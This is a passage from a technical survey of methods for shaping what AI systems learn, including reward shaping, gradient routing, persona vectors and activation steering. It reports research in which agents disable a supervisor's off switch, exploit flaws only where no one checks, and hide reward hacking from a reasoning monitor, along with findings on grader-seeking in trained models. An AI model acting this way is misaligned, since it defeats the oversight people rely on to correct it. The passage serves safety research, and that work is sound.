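| Between A and B forever | 0 | 11.6 | −5 |

Since the agent can't change where it starts, subtracting the same amount from every route leaves their order unchanged, and the best policy stays the best. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it holds whatever the agent currently knows. According to Abel and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko later extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training, so an engineer can revise them while watching the agent.

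The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how the agent learns it. If Φ is the best return obtainable from each state (9 for A and 10 for B), every correct move earns exactly 0 and waiting earns about −1, so the agent can learn from immediate rewards alone. If Φ is 9 for A and 0 for B, moving to B earns −9 and waiting in A earns −0.9. The direct route is still best, but an agent that rarely explores may wait in A for a very long time before learning this, and a neural network that trains for a limited time may never learn it.

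Abel and colleagues also cite a proof by Wiewiora and colleagues that, for some learners, shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates. An engineer can therefore shift part of the learned state through the reward, without being able to read or write that state directly. The engineer does need to know the task well enough to choose a good Φ.

### When a supervisor overrides an action

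A supervisor may also replace the agent's action with another, as when a safety driver brakes for a self-driving car. Ideally, the agent would not learn to rely on the driver or to avoid being overridden.

Langlois and Everitt analysed this with what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Langlois and Everitt add a function *P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* actually takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's activations and lets the network act only if they look acceptable.

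How the agent responds depends on its update rule. Three of the four algorithms studied keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of each action in each state. After each action, they move the estimate for that state and action towards the reward plus γ times a value for the next state. They differ in how they obtain the next state's value.

| Algorithm | Value it uses for the next state | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
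|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest estimate among the available actions | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The estimate for the action that actually takes place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, since it compares the total rewards of whole policies | Yes | No |

Suppose a robot can take a short route to a place where it would choose "go", worth 10, but a supervisor there makes it stop, which is worth 0. It can also take a route worth 5 on which it first disables the supervisor's switch. Q-learning values the short route at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it uses the value of the best action, even though the supervisor prevents that action, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the stop that actually happened, which makes the short route worth 0, so the robot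 disables the switch.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The proof requires every action to be taken repeatedly in every state. If the supervisor always blocks "go", the robot never gets data about that action, and its estimate of the action's value stays at its initial value.

Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In the whisky test shown in the table, drinking earns the agent a small reward but makes its later actions mostly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored this damage, just as they ignored interventions.

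Another test let agents choose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and they could exploit a flaw in the reward in either setting. Doing the task as intended earned 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earned 3 and 1. Whenever an agent chose reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent received a penalty of 3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where the supervisor did not check. Evolution strategies found a policy that did the task as intended in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Langlois and Everitt write that the agents with the lowest rewards were arguably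 the best, because they made the faulty reward obvious.

What the software records also affects what an agent learns from an override. Abel and colleagues' program records the blocked move as the agent's own choice and attaches a bad reward to it. To the algorithm, the block is then part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns from it. With the same kind of record, a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky. An engineer can therefore decide how an agent will respond to overrides by choosing the update rule and what the software records, without knowing the agent's learned state.

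### Reward depends on what the model already does

Language models usually learn from reward through policy-gradient methods, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Because these methods directly optimize total reward, they respond to overrides more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning, provided the software records the model's own choices.

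They also depend heavily on what the model already does. In the calculation that explained inoculation prompting, fine-tuning on an example of a behaviour with probability *p* pushed the model's score for it by 1 − *p*. With a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the push has the same size but happens only when the model produces the behaviour, which is a fraction *p* of the time. The average push is therefore

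*p*(1 − *p*)

For a behaviour with a probability of 2%, fine-tuning gives a push of 0.98 and reward gives one of about 0.02. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that 64 attempts will all fail, leaving no success for reward to strengthen. The same reward could quickly improve a model that already succeeds one time in five. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general formula, in which the change in an attempt's probability is again proportional to its current probability.

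*TrajEvolve* (2026) describes existing methods as only making a model more likely to sample reasoning it could already produce. Its method removes redundant steps from the model's attempts, then trains the model on the edited versions. The model learned faster in the early stages with this method. An engineer can also start with easier tasks or first fine-tune on a few worked solutions, but needs to know the model's current success rate to tell whether either is necessary.

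The limit applies only to individual steps. Each step can strengthen only what the current model produces, but thousands of steps can take the model a long way from where it began. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied tasks where the target behaviour could not be elicited from the original model, and found that the models' written reasoning drifted into odd and apparently nonsensical language. This kind of reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, and Koller proves that it places no limit on such drift, whereas fine-tuning on example texts does. Koller also proves that limiting the drift necessarily limits the expected reward.

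### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch it cheating, so penalising any cheating that appears there may seem natural. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model.

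Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though it had risen by about a quarter.

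The penalty could encourage silent hacking because the model already hacked silently some of the time. Those hacks earned the reward for passing without the penalty, so training would tend to reinforce them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

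### Models that side with the grader

Changing the reward may also teach a model about the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) instead of the task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two models apart.

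Researchers took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each checkpoint on different sets of synthetic documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished. They used documents because a capable model might disbelieve the same statement in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. They then gave each version a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

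| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards completion | After documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so testing it with the documents mainly showed that it would become honest if the grader seemed to reward honesty.

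A broader test used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents does not alone explain the trend.

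Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Training it to hack its rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Both results could be right, since o3 showed only a small gap early in its run.

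The o3 result complicates attempts to correct a model through its reward. If an engineer penalises a misbehaviour, the model may learn only that this grader penalises it in this setting, and then pass the next test for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalise a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

### Why traits spread during training

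Why would reinforcement learning favour a trait that nobody set out to reward? In a simple model, let *p* be the share of attempts that show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Let *r*₁ be the average reward of those attempts and *r*₀ the average reward of the rest. If training increases each kind of attempt in proportion to its share and to how far its reward exceeds the average, then one step changes *p* by

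Δ*p* = η*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

The trait spreads whenever *r*₁ is higher than *r*₀, even if the trait only accompanies the rewarded behaviour. Suppose 1% of attempts show the trait, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of attempts without it. With η = 1 and small changes at each step, the trait reaches half of all attempts after about 46 steps.

Training on more varied tasks favors general habits over tricks that work in only one environment. If all the training takes place in one environment, a trick that works only there and raises the success rate by 50 percentage points spreads five times as fast as a habit that raises it by 10 points in every environment. If the same amount of training is spread equally over 100 environments, the trick is reinforced only a hundredth as much. The habit is reinforced as much as before, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries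 over to the others, so it now spreads 20 times as fast as the trick. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model of this kind to study reward-seeking, and finds that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is uncomfortable for developers, who often add variety because they want good behaviour to generalise.

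An engineer can measure *p*, *r*₁ and *r*₀ by reading and scoring a sample of attempts, without examining any weights. This works only for traits visible in the attempts, and the Gemini run shows how a penalty can make a trait less visible. All three numbers change as the model trains, so the engineer has to measure them again during training.

When two motives earn the same reward, *r*₁ − *r*₀ is zero and reward can't favour either one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do about equally well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting could help well-intentioned motives compete by making the intended behaviour the same as the rewarded one.

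A model's earlier training may determine which motive it learns when the reward doesn't. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment drove how the agents' goals carried over. An engineer who changes the reward late in training therefore needs to know both how the agent behaves now and what it was trained on earlier.

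## Constraining what each training step can change

An engineer can leave both the data and the reward alone and change what the update rule does with them. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each weight's slope by a number before subtracting it:

*w′* = *w* − η*m*∇*L*

Here *m* is a mask, a list with one number for each weight. A 1 lets the weight learn from the example as usual, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Using the same mask for every example only freezes part of the network, as engineers already do when they train an adapter. Varying the mask by example also lets the engineer decide where the network stores what it learns from each one.

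### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used masks of this kind to build networks with removable parts. To remove an unwanted skill, an engineer follows four steps:

1. Before training, reserve a region of the network, usually by adding some extra neurons.
2. Label training examples that teach the unwanted skill. The labels may be incomplete.
3. Train on everything. For labelled examples, block the updates to weights outside the region. For all other examples, update the whole network.
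4. After training, delete the region, then train briefly on ordinary data to repair any damage.

The engineer never has to find where the network stores the skill, because they chose the place in advance. Reserving the region and deleting it are both state-blind, since the region contains only random numbers when the engineer reserves it, and they can delete it without reading what it contains. Finding a skill in a finished network is much harder. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers removed the neurons associated with it, perhaps because the researchers had not identified exactly the right neurons.

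In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the model learn only through one chosen activation in each of 13 layers. After training, adding a single number to that activation made the model write about California. Researchers normally have to search for a direction with this effect after training.

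They then tried to remove a topic from a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering them out removed the topic in the way that best withstood retraining. But whenever some labels were missing, routing and deletion removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. The model also got worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

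### Why unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Routing can beat filtering with the same labels, even though an unlabelled forest story updates the whole network. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the region contains useful features, they help the network predict unlabelled examples too, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

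A learner with four weights shows the effect. Suppose it answers (*ab* + *cd*)*x*, with *a* and *b* in the reserved region, and that the unwanted skill is answering 2*x*. All four weights start at 0.1. Labelled lessons change only *a* and *b*, and suppose they have raised both to 1. The learner now answers 1.01 to *x* = 1. It then receives an unlabelled lesson (1, 2), which updates every weight, with η = 0.1:

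*a′* = *a* + 0.1 × *b* × 0.99 = 1.099

*c′* = *c* + 0.1 × *d* × 0.99 = 0.1099

The other two weights change in the same way, so *ab* rises by 0.208 and *cd* by only 0.002. The region gets 99% of the learning because the slope for *a* is proportional to *b*, which is already large, while the slope for *c* is proportional to *d*, which is still small. If unlabelled lessons continue until the learner answers 2*x*, *cd* ends at about 0.02, and deleting the region removes nearly the whole skill. Without the labelled lessons at the start, all four weights would have grown equally, and half the skill would have survived the deletion.

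The region also lowers the error on the unlabelled lesson from 1.98 to 0.99. Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect, which would reduce the learning outside the region even if the region took no extra share.

Absorption depends on both parts of the network working on the same example. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that sends labelled text through one block of neurons and all other text through another. That method sent unlabelled forest stories through the ordinary block, so the forest block couldn't help predict them, and deleting the forest block removed the topic only when every forest story was labelled. In the California model, the chosen activation also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California".

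A test closer to the practical aim gave less clear results. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general educational text by 1.94, so at first the deletion damaged the whole model. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the increases were 0.18 on the hazardous text and 0.03 on the general text. Some of the removal therefore lasted, but retraining on two documents is a weak attempt to undo it.

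### Noisy labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at chosen activations, which also alters the gradients in earlier layers and lets some weights outside the region learn from labelled examples. The variant calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those for weights outside the region to zero. It also switches the region off for a set of examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

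Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units for Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With a fifth of it unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

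This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If the trend continues, the labels used for routing can be less accurate in larger models, but a model with 64 million weights is very small to extrapolate from.

The researchers also measured which weights unlabelled examples would change if no mask were applied. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, and English text mostly the others, as absorption predicts.

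Their more realistic test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An existing classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles filed under other subjects. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter.

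The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the biology tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training, by disrupting activations | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. With perfect labels, filtering would be simpler, and Shilov and colleagues don't expect masking to beat it. They also expect a masked model to use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't do anything dangerous.

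An engineer can also keep the region instead of deleting it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A company could then switch on the virology module only for approved researchers. For five combinations of capabilities, this took a fifth as much training as making a separate filtered model for each, and adding more combinations would not require more training.

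### Routing faulty rewards

In reinforcement learning, penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning illustrated. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the reward for cheating in place and using the monitor only to choose which weights learn from that reward.

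Engineers freeze a trained model and add two small adapters of equal size, called "retain" and "forget", to every layer. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only the forget adapter learns from it. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. After training, engineers delete the forget adapter and keep the retain adapter. On flagged attempts, the software also doubles the forget adapter's update to make up for the blocked update to the retain adapter. Otherwise, training would reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a penalty.

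Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind. A reward penalty eliminated that kind, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who could see only the monitor's reports would have thought the model had stopped cheating.

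With routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted one adapter, the model's total hacking rate was 1.6%, down from 4.7% before training. When cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Routing was essential, because when the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts. But in a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as routing and needed no special training software.

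The forget adapter had learned something broader than one specific hack. On a different set of programming problems, the full model hacked 40% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which it had never done in training. Deleting the adapter reduced the hacking rate to 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%.

Six toy tasks with a much smaller model show more clearly how a monitor's blind spot matters. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a small unintended bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". When training penalized flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed", writing for example that a banana is indeed yellow. When training used routing instead, the model used such words freely during training and stopped after deletion.

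Routing can fail if the monitor misses too much. In a similar task with sums, the monitor caught "indeed" but missed the other words, and routing worked. When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor missed "indeed" but caught the other words, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. Before training, most of the model's hacks on this task contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor probably missed most of the early ones. An engineer therefore needs to know something about the model's current behaviour, such as whether the monitor catches the hacks the model already tends to use.

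Routing also can't teach a task that the model never attempts honestly. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to hack every prompt, which left no honest attempts to reinforce, and a penalty did slightly better than routing. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. To prevent this, Ward and colleagues did some training with only the retain adapter switched on, using a separate set of tasks that allowed no cheating. For the toy tasks, they instead used the original task with a penalty. Without this extra training, performance fell almost to zero on two of the toy tasks.

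They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents. Half of the recordings showed cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the fine-tuned model to look for ways around the tests, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. Qwen3-32B without this fine-tuning cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest recordings. Without that prompt, nearly every method cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the methods are hard to compare. The experiment had only one training run per method, and it isn't necessarily better for a model to refuse when a security tester asks it to look for loopholes.

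Absorption may not be the main reason for these results. In the 8-billion-weight experiment, the model was already earning full reward from hacks that the monitor caught, so discovering others would have added little reward. This can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the data there were fixed. The forget adapter may also have made undetected hacks less surprising, which would shrink the updates they cause. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they did not find the clear separation of slopes that Shilov and colleagues reported.

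Separation also depends on the design of the adapters. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation from LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds its numbers directly to an existing weight matrix. The same problem arises in a learner that answers (*f* + *r*)*x*, because the slopes for *f* and *r* are always equal. An unlabelled lesson therefore changes both by the same amount, however much *f* has already learned. Ward and colleagues instead used adapters with their own hidden neurons, which behave more like the products *ab* and *cd*.

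### Persona vectors

Gradient routing controls where in the model a change is made. An engineer can also reduce the pressure for a particular change by altering the model's activations during training. One method uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each vector is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to one character trait, such as malice.

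To find one, researchers give the model the same questions under contrasting instructions. For malice, *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses pairs such as "Prioritize cruelty in your answers" and "Prioritize kindness and helpfulness". The software records the activations *h* for each group of answers and subtracts the averages:

*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers calculate such a vector for each layer and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most when they add it. They need to name the trait and get the model to display it, but they don't need to interpret individual neurons.

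The vector can then help screen training data. For each example, the software measures how far the activations lie along *v* for the training answer and for the original model's own answer. If the training answer scores 4 and the model's own answer scores 1, training on the example would probably push the model towards the trait. According to the textbook, this can catch examples that look harmless to a language model reading the text.

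Another use is preventative steering, in which the software adds the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends. The one-number learner shows why making a model more malicious during training can keep it from learning to be malicious. Suppose *w* is at its correct value of 2, but flawed training data give the answer as 5*x*. If the software adds 3 to the weight during training, the learner already outputs 5*x*, so its error is zero and *w* stays at 2. When the software removes the 3, the learner outputs 2*x* again.

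The added vector has to have the right strength. With an added 1, training moves *w* to 4, but with an added 4, it moves *w* to 1, which is below its starting value. In a real model, the vector should cancel only the pressure along one direction, so that the model can still learn everything else in the data. If the vector also covers part of a skill that the engineer wants, training will also put less pressure on the model to learn that part.

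Ward and colleagues tried preventative steering on their arithmetic puzzles, using a vector calculated from attempts with and without hacking. The steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with routing. On a separate set of programming problems, the steered model's success rate fell from 61% to 36%, compared with 45% after training without intervention.

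*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors keep changing throughout pretraining, mostly in its early part. What they express can also change. For example, sadism became more common in the "evil" answers early on, and indirect flattery declined. An engineer should therefore calculate the vector from the model they will fine-tune, and may need to check it again during a long run.

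### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. The software deletes the unwanted concept's direction *v* from the activations during training, instead of supplying it, so the model can't use the concept to fit the data. Later layers receive nothing along *v*, so changing that part of the activations can't affect the loss, and the slope of the loss along *v* is zero. If *h* came from multiplying earlier numbers *z* by a weight matrix *W*, the training step does not change the component of *Wz* along *v* for any given *z*. When training ends, the software stops deleting the direction and the model can use the concept again.

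With this method, the engineer doesn't have to choose a strength but still has to find the right direction. The barrier is also incomplete, because earlier layers can change *z*, which changes how much *W* writes along *v*, and later layers may reconstruct the concept from other directions.

### One correction at four points

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait: filtering data, changing the reward, inoculation prompting and steering during training. Their argument for treating these as versions of one method starts from a standard result about training with a reward *r* and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best final model gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

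π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the answer's original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and raters give the one with emojis a reward that is 1 higher. With β = 0.5, training makes the emoji answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the engineer subtracts 1 from the reward for emojis, the two stay equally likely. Subtracting 2 makes the other answer about 7.4 times as likely as the emoji answer, so this method can reverse a trait as well as block it. A prompt or a steering vector instead changes π₀, making the emoji answer likely from the start.

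In a first test, the researchers planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the trained model mentioned them in half of its answers to one set of test questions. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits overall. Filtering individual tokens did worst on broad traits such as cheerfulness, which aren't confined to a few words.

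The harder tests used Dolci, a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Before training on the data, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of the preferred and rejected answers and predict which traits the data would teach. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features later changed. The predictions also revealed that Dolci teaches models to comply with unsafe requests.

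| Where the correction acts | Excess formatting | Weakened refusal of harmful requests | What it used from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Among the best, when filtering tokens | Could block the bad lesson but not strengthen refusals | A classifier that reads activations |
| Reward | Among the best | Most consistent, in models from 7 to 70 billion weights | A score that reads activations |
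| Activations | Worked less consistently | Needed a redesign | A direction, plus the ability to change activations during training |
| Prompt | Worked less consistently | No consistent improvement, so dropped | Nothing |

The formatting tests measured side effects by targeting one habit at a time, such as bold text or tables. All the methods also reduced the other habits, because the classifiers tended to detect a general style rather than a single habit. Features from the sparse autoencoder, which gave a more detailed view of the network, affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the targeted habit less.

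Steering caused a different problem with refusals. The researchers first steered against refusal on the preferred answers, expecting training to compensate by strengthening it. After training, the refusal vector had less effect on the model, and recalculating the vector only partly fixed this. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals of harmful requests, and steering made them more probable, so training pushed less against refusal. The reward correction avoids this choice because it doesn't specify a layer or a direction for the model to change.

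Changing the reward has drawbacks too. When the researchers used it to make a model more playful, performance on general benchmarks fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the correction. Strengthening the correction also didn't remove flattery that the model had before this stage of training. The flattery returned to about its earlier level and stayed there, while benchmark performance got worse.

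Narrow combinations of topic and behaviour were the hardest to correct. The researchers tried to stop the model from flattering users about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering examples of the fan fiction out of Dolci did not stop the model from writing more of it. An earlier stage of training had included many more similar examples, so other fan fiction in the later data may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

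## Altering activations while the system runs

Steering during training leaves its effect in the weights. An engineer can also alter a finished model's activations each time it runs. This does not change the weights, so the effect ends when the alterations stop.

### Adding, removing and replacing

Let *h* be the activations of one layer at one token, and let *v* be a direction of length 1. The projection *h*·*v* measures how far *h* points along *v*. Activation addition shifts every activation by the same amount *s*:

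*h′* = *h* + *sv*

Ablation removes whatever part of *h* lies along *v*:

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

Patching replaces *h* with the activation from the same place in another run:

*h′* = *h* from the other run

Capping is a milder form of ablation. It acts only when the projection is above a threshold τ, and lowers it to τ:

*h′* = *h* − max(0, *h*·*v* − τ)*v*

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and an engineer wants a chatbot to sound less cheerful. The activations average (4, 5) on cheerful answers and (1, 1) on neutral ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a projection onto *v* of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An activation of (2, −4) has a projection of −2, so it needs no correction.

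| Operation | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (2, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding −2*v* | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (0.8, −5.6), projection −4 |
| Ablating *v* | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (3.2, −2.4), projection 0 |
| Capping at 0 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (2, −4), projection −2 |

Addition makes the second token even gloomier, ablation makes it more cheerful, and capping leaves it unchanged. The neutral average (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4 rather than zero, so a cap at 1.4 would suit the goal better.

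Patching doesn't require *v*. If a cheerful prompt produces (2, 1) and a gloomy one produces (2, −4), copying the second activation into the first run tests whether that place in the network affects the tone. Researchers can also swap only the part along *v*, which turns (2, 1) into (−0.4, −2.2).

A prompt's effect can also be described as a change in activations. Heyman and Vandeputte run a model on the same answer with and without an instruction and subtract the activations to find the change the instruction makes at each token. They then train a steering method to reproduce those changes.

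### Finding a direction

As with persona vectors, subtracting averages requires access to the activations and two sets of labelled examples, but the engineer doesn't need to know how the network produces the behaviour. The engineer also has to recalculate the vector when the model changes.

Anything else that distinguishes the two sets also ends up in *v*. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* compared passages in which the open model Qwen3.5-27B decided to cheat on a coding task with passages in which it declined. The declining passages were more closely tied to finishing the task, so steering away from cheating also pushed the model towards submitting its work. The researchers noticed this by building a second direction, for how close the model was to its next action, and comparing it with the first.

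A direction can also reveal a property without affecting behaviour. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, and then adjusted the activations until the probe gave the output they wanted. If a network stores the same fact in two neurons, the probe may use one while the rest of the network uses the other, and changing the probe's neuron then has no effect on behaviour.

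Tucker and colleagues addressed this by hiding random parts of the activations while training the probe, so that it had to learn every copy of the information. They tested the method on an image classifier with an accuracy of about 51%, altering its activations to indicate whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Edits made with an ordinary one-layer probe raised accuracy to 53%, and edits made with a probe trained on partly hidden activations raised it to 54%. They did not retrain the classifier or work out how it used the information.

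### Fixed corrections and corrections that respond

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* orders steering methods by how much the correction depends on the activations during the run:

| Correction | What the software measures during the run |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector at a fixed strength | Nothing |
| Fixed vector at a strength that a controller resets for each stretch of text | Earlier activations |
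| Fixed vector, switched on for the whole answer if the prompt meets a condition | The activation on the prompt |
| Correction that grows with the projection | The current activation |
| Correction towards the region where the model's activations normally lie | The current activation, compared with a model of that region |

The first method is open-loop control, and the others use some feedback. Capping, which is not in the table, also measures the projection at every token.

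Feedback of this kind can make up for not knowing the weights, as the two-number learner shows. Its answer is *abx*, so if we treat *bx* as its activation *h*, the answer is *ah*. An engineer wants the answer 2*x*. In the state (1, 5), adding −3 to *h* gives the right answer to *x* = 1, but it gives 7 instead of 4 for *x* = 2. In the state (5, 1), the same addition gives −10 for *x* = 1. Subtracting 60% of *h* gives 2*x* in both states and for every input, because it has the same effect as multiplying *a* by 0.4.

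This works because the desired change is proportional to *h*. In a language model, the engineer also has to choose *v*, the layer and the threshold, and all three choices depend on the model.

### Steering away from reward hacking

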